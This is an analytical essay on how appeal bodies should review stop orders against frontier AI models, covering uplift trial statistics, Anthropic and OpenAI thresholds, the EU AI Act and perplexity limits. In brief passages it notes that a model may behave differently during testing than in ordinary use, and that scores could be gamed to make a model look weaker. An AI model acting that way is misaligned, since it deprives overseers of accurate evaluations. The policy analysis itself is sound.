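In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3", a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests that included expert red-teaming, virology questions and a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. People with Opus 4 scored about 63% in that trial, roughly 2.5 times the score of people who had only the internet (about 25%). Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This was enough to require the stricter safeguards, because the company's policy at the time allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

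The precaution did not stop the model, but stricter safeguards also block harmless requests from scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on a later model, Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce such mistakes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on riskier work in virology and toxicology.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a finding. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its rivals do not.

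A finding that a model is below a threshold can be just as uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either. Under the rule Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, such doubts might have been enough to treat both models as over the threshold.

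OpenAI made a precautionary finding about Astra in August, then released GPT-6 Astra in early September. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as the first OpenAI model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The joint lab's appeal body should therefore expect some disputes about whether new safeguards are good enough to end a stop, even when both sides accept that the model is dangerous.

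### What can forty volunteers prove?

The joint lab's trial, with 11 successes out of 20 against 4 out of 20, gave a ratio of 2.75. To find the 95% interval, a statistician would usually work with the ratio's natural logarithm, which is 1.01. The standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/11 − 1/20 + 1/4 − 1/20) ≈ 0.49.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.05 to 1.97. Converted back to ratios, it runs from about 1.05 to 7.2. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the comparison group, because only four people in it succeeded.

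The estimate is above the authority's line of 2, but the interval includes many values below it. With no prior view of the ratio, the chance that the model helps at all is about 98%, and the chance of a doubling is about 74%. Whether 74% is enough depends on the burden of proof, the rule about who must prove what and how convincingly. An appeal body that reviewed the finding afresh would reach these results:

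| Burden of proof | Do the data meet it? | Stop order |
|---|---|---|
| The authority must be 95% sure of a doubling | No | Falls |
| The authority must show that a doubling is more likely than not | Yes | Stands |
| The authority must show at least a 10% chance of a doubling | Yes | Stands |
| The developer must be 95% sure that there is no doubling | No | Stands |

Both sides could agree on every number and still disagree about who should win. A 75% burden of proof would be even worse, because the result would depend on small differences between statistical methods.

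A strict burden can even decide the appeal before the trial begins. If the authority must show that the whole 95% interval is above 2, and four novices in the comparison group succeed, then all 20 novices with the model would have to succeed, since 19 would leave the lower end at about 1.97. If the developer must instead show that the whole interval is below 2, it would fail even if only one novice with the model succeeded, because the upper end would be about 2.04. These approximations are rough for such small groups, but they show that a trial of this size would hardly ever allow either side to meet its burden.

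If the success rates stayed at 55% and 20%, the authority would need about 183 people in each group to raise the lower end of the confidence interval above 2. The charter's drafters should choose the burden of proof and the trial size together, and say what happens when the authority has no time for a trial that large. EU law would let it act on less evidence, though *Pfizer* would still require scientific data to support the concern.

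### What can an outsider verify?

The wording of a threshold is public, so an appeal body can always examine it, but the wording may give it little to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines CB-2 by whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. METR quotes both an EU code of practice that asks for measurable risk tiers and Microsoft's explanation that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible.

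A numerical estimate narrows a dispute over a capability threshold but doesn't settle it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers, among other things, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5.2 had crossed it. Mowshowitz objected, and cites METR's estimate that AI had sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. But Anthropic's policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers, since doubling research effort need not double progress. An appeal body would first have to decide whether METR had measured the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers.

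That finding also affects who else may review the evidence. Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the published risk report omits important information. The company's oversight trust can request a review in other cases. So a mistaken finding that a model is below the threshold could remove the compulsory review that might have caught the mistake. The joint lab could avoid this by requiring outside review whenever a result comes within a set distance of the threshold.

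An appeal body can see a flaw in the authority's doubling rule itself without any knowledge of biology. If more than half the novices in the comparison group succeed, no model can double their success rate, because the doubled rate would exceed 100%. As public AI tools improve, a comparison group that uses them will do better, and eventually no model could meet the threshold. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, avoids that problem but counts help that attackers can already get elsewhere.

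Scoring is easier to verify, provided the authority keeps the novices' plans. New graders could mark the plans again without knowing which group wrote each one. If they counted one fewer success in the model group and one more in the other, the result would be 10 against 5, a ratio of exactly 2. The graders would need security clearance, because a successful plan is dangerous to circulate. Benchmarks need checking too. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors.

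An appeal body can work out what follows from the sample size with simple arithmetic. Small samples are also common outside human trials. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict experimental results, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI fairly calls the test exploratory. An authority that used it as the main ground for a stop would have to explain why 21 results were enough.

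The testers' effort is the most difficult part to check. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. These problems mostly make a model look safer than it is, so they matter more when someone challenges a decision to let training continue. The joint lab's development side might argue that a test made the model look more dangerous than it is, because the testers gave novices more help than a real attacker would have.

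An appeal body can read the testers' logs, but it would learn more from having someone else test the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such outside test, which the biosecurity organisation ran for OpenAI. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, including a version without biological safeguards, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One early version, with some outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

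People without such access can check much less. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assesses Anthropic's CB-2 finding from public evidence and notes that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. An outsider with access to the model can rerun an automated test with little effort, but would have to recruit new experts to repeat a trial.

An appeal body can check an inference on paper by looking for a step that the evidence does not support. For example, when 27 of 32 people say they could not have done the work without Mythos 5.2, they are estimating what would have happened without the model, which a comparison group would show. Outsiders cannot check the inference behind an order issued without public reasons, like the US order against Fable and Mythos.

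No measurement can show how much caution is right, so the appeal body can check only whether the authority applied the burden that the charter sets, and whether it applied the same one to earlier models. Procedure is much easier to check because dated records show when the authority finished its analysis, what it gave the development side and whether it answered the objections it received.

### Classification under the EU AI Act

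The EU's AI Act uses both a number and a judgment of danger to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

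The developer may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. In deciding whether to do so, it considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

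A developer that receives such a designation can request a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a designated model could be out of date before its developer can request a reassessment.

A developer can also challenge the classification in the General Court, which would review the technical assessment only for manifest error. The court has more power over fines, because the AI Act gives it full jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Full jurisdiction does not extend to an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest thing in the AI Act to a stop order.

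The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, and no court is known to have ruled on a classification under them. Two older EU laws that classify online platforms by size best indicate how such a case might go.

The Digital Markets Act presumes that very large platform companies are "gatekeepers" with special obligations. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, met the numerical thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU and a company value of €75 billion. It argued that most of its value came from China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms. In *ByteDance v Commission* (2024), the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to designate ByteDance a gatekeeper, about eight months after the company sued. The court held that ByteDance's arguments did not "manifestly" call the presumption into question, as the law required. It found some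 errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none that changed the result.

*Zalando v Commission* (2025) concerned how to count a platform's users. The Digital Services Act gives extra duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, an online fashion shop, had about 83 million, but argued that only those who saw other sellers' products should count, by its estimate about 31 million. It could not identify those users, so the General Court let the Commission count everyone. Later that year Amazon challenged the 45 million threshold and lost, because judges allow lawmakers wide discretion over where to set such thresholds.

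An AI developer whose model had clearly used more than 10²⁵ operations would probably face the same difficulty as ByteDance. It would do better to present detailed evidence that the model is weak than to argue that computing power is a poor measure. A developer whose model was below the threshold would have a better chance, because the Commission could not rely on the presumption and would have to defend a judgment about the model's capabilities or impact.

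### The dispute over perplexity

Computing power is easy to check in a developer's records but is becoming a worse proxy for ability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, so the 10²⁶ threshold in California's AI safety law, SB 53, could miss some of the most capable models.

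In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Models read text in pieces called tokens. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p* each time, then over *N* tokens

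perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on limits with safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

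OpenAI also published the figures for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. An appeal body with the model and the text could check such a figure much faster than it could repeat an uplift trial.

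OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which other labs cannot use to test theirs. Labs also split text into tokens differently, which changes perplexity even when models predict equally well. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, while another splits it into 200 tokens and gives each one in two. They predict the passage equally well, since 4¹⁰⁰ equals 2²⁰⁰, but their perplexities are 4 and 2. Measuring per character would give these two models the same score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that differences in data and training also make scores hard to compare.

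The larger problem is that perplexity measures a model as it stands after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which developers use next to reward the model for completing tasks well. A perplexity limit would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 alike, for example. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they had roughly the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index.

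Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and praised the measure as a research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Pachocki had already conceded part of this, listing advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing labs among the challenges.

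Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models published for anyone to run, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the most advanced labs followed the same pattern, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly if the limit left them no other way to improve.

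Gaming would be a problem for an appeal body too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its high perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. An appeal body that could check only the perplexity score would have to clear the model. If the charter let the body ask whether the score reflected the model's abilities, the body would again have to judge those abilities.

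Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity limits would be useful alongside other measures. The joint lab could use such a limit to decide when the authority must test a model, and base stop orders only on the test results. The development side would then have little to gain from appealing against the limit, since crossing it would only lead to a test. The authority should also be free to test models that score below the limit, because a developer could otherwise avoid testing by gaming the score.

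## Which standard makes fewer costly mistakes about AI stop orders?

An appeal body can keep a stop on a model that never crossed the threshold, or lift the stop on one that did. Closer review makes the first mistake less common but usually makes the second more common, so the better standard depends on how often each one happens and how much harm it does. The short calculation below illustrates this with hypothetical figures, since nobody has measured how often authorities are wrong when they stop AI models.

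### A thousand models

Suppose an authority tests 1,000 models, of which 200 have crossed the threshold. It stops 180 of those and misses 20. It also wrongly stops 120 of the other 800. Of its 300 stop orders, 180 (60%) are right.

Every developer appeals. Under fresh review, the appeal body lifts 80% of the wrong stops (96) but also 20% of the right ones (36). Under deferential review, it lifts 40% of the wrong stops (48) and 2% of the right ones (3.6 on average).

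Each wrong stop that stays in force counts as a harm of 1, and each correct stop that the appeal body lifts counts as a harm of *L*. If *L* is 5, letting a dangerous model go ahead is five times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

| | Wrong stops kept | Right stops lifted | Total cost | If *L* = 1 | If *L* = 5 | If *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
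| Fresh review | 24 | 36 | 24 + 36*L* | 60 | 204 | 744 |
| Deferential review | 72 | 3.6 | 72 + 3.6*L* | 76 | 90 | 144 |

Fresh and deferential review have equal totals when 24 + 36*L* = 72 + 3.6*L*, which gives *L* = 48/32.4, or about 1.5. Deferential review and no appeal have equal totals when 72 + 3.6*L* = 120, which gives *L* = 48/3.6, or about 13. So fresh review is best when *L* is below about 1.5, deferential review is best when *L* is between about 1.5 and 13, and allowing no appeal is best when *L* is above about 13. The 20 misses add 20*L* to every row, so they do not affect the choice.

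### How sure must the appeal body be?

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single order. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. Lifting the stop has an expected cost of *pL*, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Lifting is better only if *pL* < 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* < 1/(1 + *L*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the appeal body should lift the stop when *p* is below 50%. That threshold falls to 20% if *L* is 4 and to 5% if *L* is 19.

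The limits of 1.5 and 13 also follow from the rule. Only 7% of the orders that deferential review lifts are right, so lifting them is justified unless *L* exceeds 13. If fresh review lifts the same orders and about 80 more, 40% of the additional orders are right, and lifting them is justified only if *L* is below 1.5.

At the joint lab, the trial of forty novices gave about a 74% chance of a doubling. At that probability, the appeal body should lift the stop only if *L* is below 0.35, meaning that a wrong stop is at least about 2.9 times as bad as a dangerous model going ahead. But the 74% assumed no prior view. If only one in five tested models crosses the threshold, the same evidence suggests a probability of roughly 42%, and lifting the stop is better for any *L* below about 1.4. The two sides could therefore agree about the trial but disagree about how common dangerous models are.

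"All the evidence" includes the authority's own finding. In the example, the chance that a model is over the threshold is 20% before testing and 60% once the authority has stopped it. An appeal body that gives the finding no weight discards that information, unless it has redone the work behind the finding.

### Reading the same tests twice

The figures for fresh review depend on the appeal body catching 80% of wrong stops, whatever their cause. It would be unlikely to do that if it only reread the authority's tests. For example, 60 of the 120 false alarms might come from the authority misreading sound tests, and the other 60 from tests that were themselves misleading, as when an unusually weak comparison group made the model look powerful.

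The appeal body can still lift 80% of the first 60 wrong stops, which is 48. In the second 60 cases, the results look just like those of a dangerous model, so it lifts only 12, the same 20% rate as for right stops. In total it now lifts 60 wrong stops instead of 96, and fresh review costs 60 + 36*L*.

A body applying deferential review looks mainly for misreadings anyway, so the cost of that standard might stay at 72 + 3.6*L*. Fresh review would then have the lower cost only if *L* were below about 0.37. This is a strong objection to fresh review by a body that cannot commission its own tests. The objection is weaker if most false alarms come from bad reasoning, which a second reader can find in the written record.

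### Second chances and second vetoes

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of combining two fallible judgments of a project. In a "polyarchy", the project goes ahead if either judge accepts it. In a "hierarchy", both must accept it. If each judge accepts a given project with probability *q*, independently of the other, a polyarchy accepts it with probability 2*q* − *q*² and a hierarchy with probability *q*². The first probability is never smaller than the second, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

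An appeal against a stop order gives an AI model a second chance, as in a polyarchy. Suppose the second body is exactly as accurate as the authority, which clears 85% of harmless models and 10% of dangerous ones:

| Who must clear the model | Harmless models that go ahead (of 800) | Dangerous models that go ahead (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| The authority alone | 680 | 20 |
| Either body | 782 | 38 |
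| Both bodies | 578 | 2 |

The second chance frees 102 more harmless models and 18 more dangerous ones, so it is the better choice if *L* is below 102/18, or about 5.7. Above that, a second veto is better. Sah and Stiglitz showed that second chances do better when a larger share of projects is good. If 400 of the 1,000 AI models had crossed the threshold instead of 200, the limit would fall from 5.7 to about 2.1. A joint lab whose models kept getting more capable might therefore want to make appeals gradually harder to win.

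In this example, a single authority is never better than both alternatives, but only because the example assumes a second review costs nothing. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the benefit of more evaluation against its cost.

### Appeals against a decision not to stop

If only the developer can appeal, review can lift stops but cannot catch the 20 dangerous models the authority missed. A charter could let someone else, such as a member state or an outside evaluator, appeal when the authority clears a model.

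If all 700 clearances could be appealed, an appeal body that was right 80% of the time would stop 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 136 of the 680 harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if *L* is above 8.5. Limiting appeals to results close to the threshold works much better. If the 50 closest cases included 10 of the dangerous models, the appeal body would stop 8 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones, which is worthwhile whenever *L* is above 1.

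### Where the calculation can mislead

A wrong stop does harm until someone lifts it. If a model is useful for six months and an appeal takes two, each wrong stop does a third of a unit of harm even when the developer wins. The total harm is then 56 + 36*L* under fresh review and 88 + 3.6*L* under deferential review. Both limits fall by a third, to about 1 and 9, because a late correction prevents less harm.

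A rival may also carry on while the joint lab stops. If there were an even chance that a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model and cause the same harm, a stop would prevent only half as much harm on average. An *L* of 20 would fall to 10, and deferential review would replace no appeal as the choice with the lowest expected loss. But a stop can slow rivals too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Dario Amodei would add export controls, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and stronger security. *L* depends as much on whether such measures work as on the test results.

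Authorities also change their behaviour when they expect review. Suppose that under fresh review the authority became cautious and stopped only 160 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones. Including the 20 additional dangerous models it would miss, the total loss under fresh review would be 16 + 52*L*, which is lower than under deferential review only if *L* is below about 1.2. Some US scholars fear that strict review slows rulemaking, which would have a similar effect.

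*L* is the hardest input to settle. If a wrong stop costs a developer $100 million, a model with a 50% chance of causing $1 billion in damage gives an *L* of 5, and deferential review is best. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage gives an *L* of 100, and no appeal is best. But if the wrong stop costs $1 billion, *L* for the first model is only 0.5, which favours fresh review. All of these figures are plausible. Developers' behaviour is some guide to the cost of waiting. Anthropic, for example, has voluntarily delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. This evidence is limited, though, because a company can't plan for a stop order the way it can for a voluntary pause.

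### Trusting the safety body

Supporters of a powerful safety body can argue that it has better evidence than any appeal body could get. *The Frontier Scenario*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes such a body using a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Ten to twelve government examiners work permanently inside the company and learn which of its tests are rigorous. A separate team of federal specialists, who test for the same kind of risk at every large developer, then evaluates each new model with tools the company has never seen.

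In the story, the company's tests put a model just below the threshold for cyberattacks, and the federal team's tests put it above. The company gets seven days to respond. It keeps the model out of internal use while it strengthens and reruns its tests, and the dispute ends within weeks without an outside appeal. The company had set and published the threshold itself. The federal team has 30 days for its tests unless it justifies an extension, because "a gate without a timetable is an indefinite hold". These safeguards protect against an arbitrary authority, but they help less against an honest one whose tests are wrong.

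Amodei has moved partway towards this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but wants to slow it down. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he would let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, subject to "a well-defined administrative process". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the result as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. The quoted phrase implies that the government would have to follow rules and give reasons, but it is compatible with either deferential or fresh review.

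A bill that Anthropic had drafted a few weeks earlier would give the government much less power. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the confidential text, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order. The model could go ahead if either the department or the judge saw no such danger, so the developer would get a second chance without having to appeal. Any delay would postpone the stop instead of prolonging it.

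OpenAI's proposal is weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan's evaluator cannot block a deployment, so a developer would have no stop order to appeal.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November principles met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics object less to the powers than to who is proposing them. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) had already asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. Neely warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet, and expects the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to determine how the draft bill works. That expectation seems right, because a judge who required strong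 proof of imminent danger could leave the power almost unused, even if the statute called for deference on the science.

### Guarding against overreach

The opposing view rests on the possibility that the authority is not honestly trying to find dangerous models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes licensing AI models the way the FDA licenses medicines, but considers even that better than the White House's informal system. Under licensing, Congress would set the limits, and restrictions would come with public reasons and a chance for scientific critique and appeal. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its Fable and Mythos models back.

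The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that the bypass the government cited also worked on rival models, which the government left alone. It also fears that countries which see the United States cut off a model without explanation will build their own models. A calculation based on one developer's losses leaves out that harm. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the administration had still not published its framework for vetting models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

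On this view, the 60% in the example is no reason to defer. A stop order is evidence of danger only if the authority based it on tests. If officials issue an order to punish a company, the probability of danger stays at 20%, and the rule favours lifting the order for any *L* below 4.

This is a good argument for checking motives, procedure and consistency strictly, but a weaker one for deciding the science afresh. An appeal body can often detect a pretext without re-deciding the science, as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon case.

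### A standard for each question

Others would divide the finding and review each part by its own standard, much as the *Just Security* article proposed for the Pentagon dispute. The reasoning about shared tests supports this position, because an appeal body can interpret a charter or compare dates as well as the authority can, and its errors there have little to do with errors in the tests. But it may just repeat the authority's mistake when it judges what the test results mean.

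A legal or procedural error in a stop order is weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous. If such errors were equally common in right and wrong stops, 60% of the orders lifted because of them would be right, and lifting them would do more good than harm only if *L* were below about 0.67. A national veto, as in the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, has the same weakness. A divided standard therefore works better if the appeal body can correct an error without releasing the model.

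### Keeping the stop in force

The charter can keep a stop in force during an appeal or suspend it until the ruling. Suppose that suspension spares a harmless model two months of delay, worth a third of a unit, and gives a dangerous one a 10% chance of doing its harm before the ruling. If 60% of stops are correct, suspension avoids an expected loss of about 0.13 units per order (0.4 × 1/3) and adds an expected loss of 0.06*L* (0.6 × 0.1 × *L*). Suspension is therefore better only if *L* is below about 2.2.

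Most drafters would probably put *L* higher than that and keep the stop in force, perhaps with a deadline like those for emergency orders in aviation. The appeal body could still allow low-risk work, such as fixing the model's safeguards. An order that lapsed automatically at the deadline would be riskier, because the development side could gain by delaying access to the model. The charter could extend the deadline by the length of any delay that the development side causes.

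### Ordering a new test

When the appeal body doubts a stop, it could order a new test and leave the stop in place until the result arrives, instead of lifting it. Under fresh review it doubts 132 orders, of which 36 rightly stopped dangerous models and 96 wrongly stopped harmless ones. Suppose the new test is as accurate as the authority's but makes its errors independently. It would clear 10% of the dangerous models (3.6) and 85% of the harmless ones (about 82). About 14 harmless models would therefore stay stopped, in addition to the 24 whose stops the appeal body never doubted.

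The total cost is about 38 + 3.6*L*, which is lower than under deferential review at every value of *L*. Even if the new test uses up a third of each harmless model's useful life, the cost rises only to about 66 + 3.6*L*. Lifting the stops immediately would then be better only if *L* were below about 1.3.

These gains depend on the new test being independent. Forty more novices would reduce the effect of chance, but if the comparison group again had only the tools of 2021, the new trial would repeat any mistake in that choice. The appeal body should therefore state its doubts and have the new test address them. It should also consider how long the test would take, since the model could be obsolete before a trial large enough to establish a doubling is finished.

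### Adding independent assessors

Assessors with technical training could make fresh review more accurate. If they halved the share of right stops that the appeal body lifts, from 20% to 10%, the weighted total of mistakes under fresh review would be 24 + 18*L*. Fresh review would then beat deferential review for *L* up to about 3.3, instead of 1.5.

The assessors would need to bring something the authority lacks. The resident examiners in the Unicorn story could explain how a company ran its tests, but after years of working alongside the same staff, they might share the staff's assumptions. Outside specialists with their own tools would be more likely to notice a mistake that the examiners and staff had both made. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton there should be AI expertise that AI companies do not own.

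Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny. An evaluator hoping for another contract could still have a reason to please the lab. For an appeal, the joint lab could pay into a fund in advance and let the appeal body choose the assessors.
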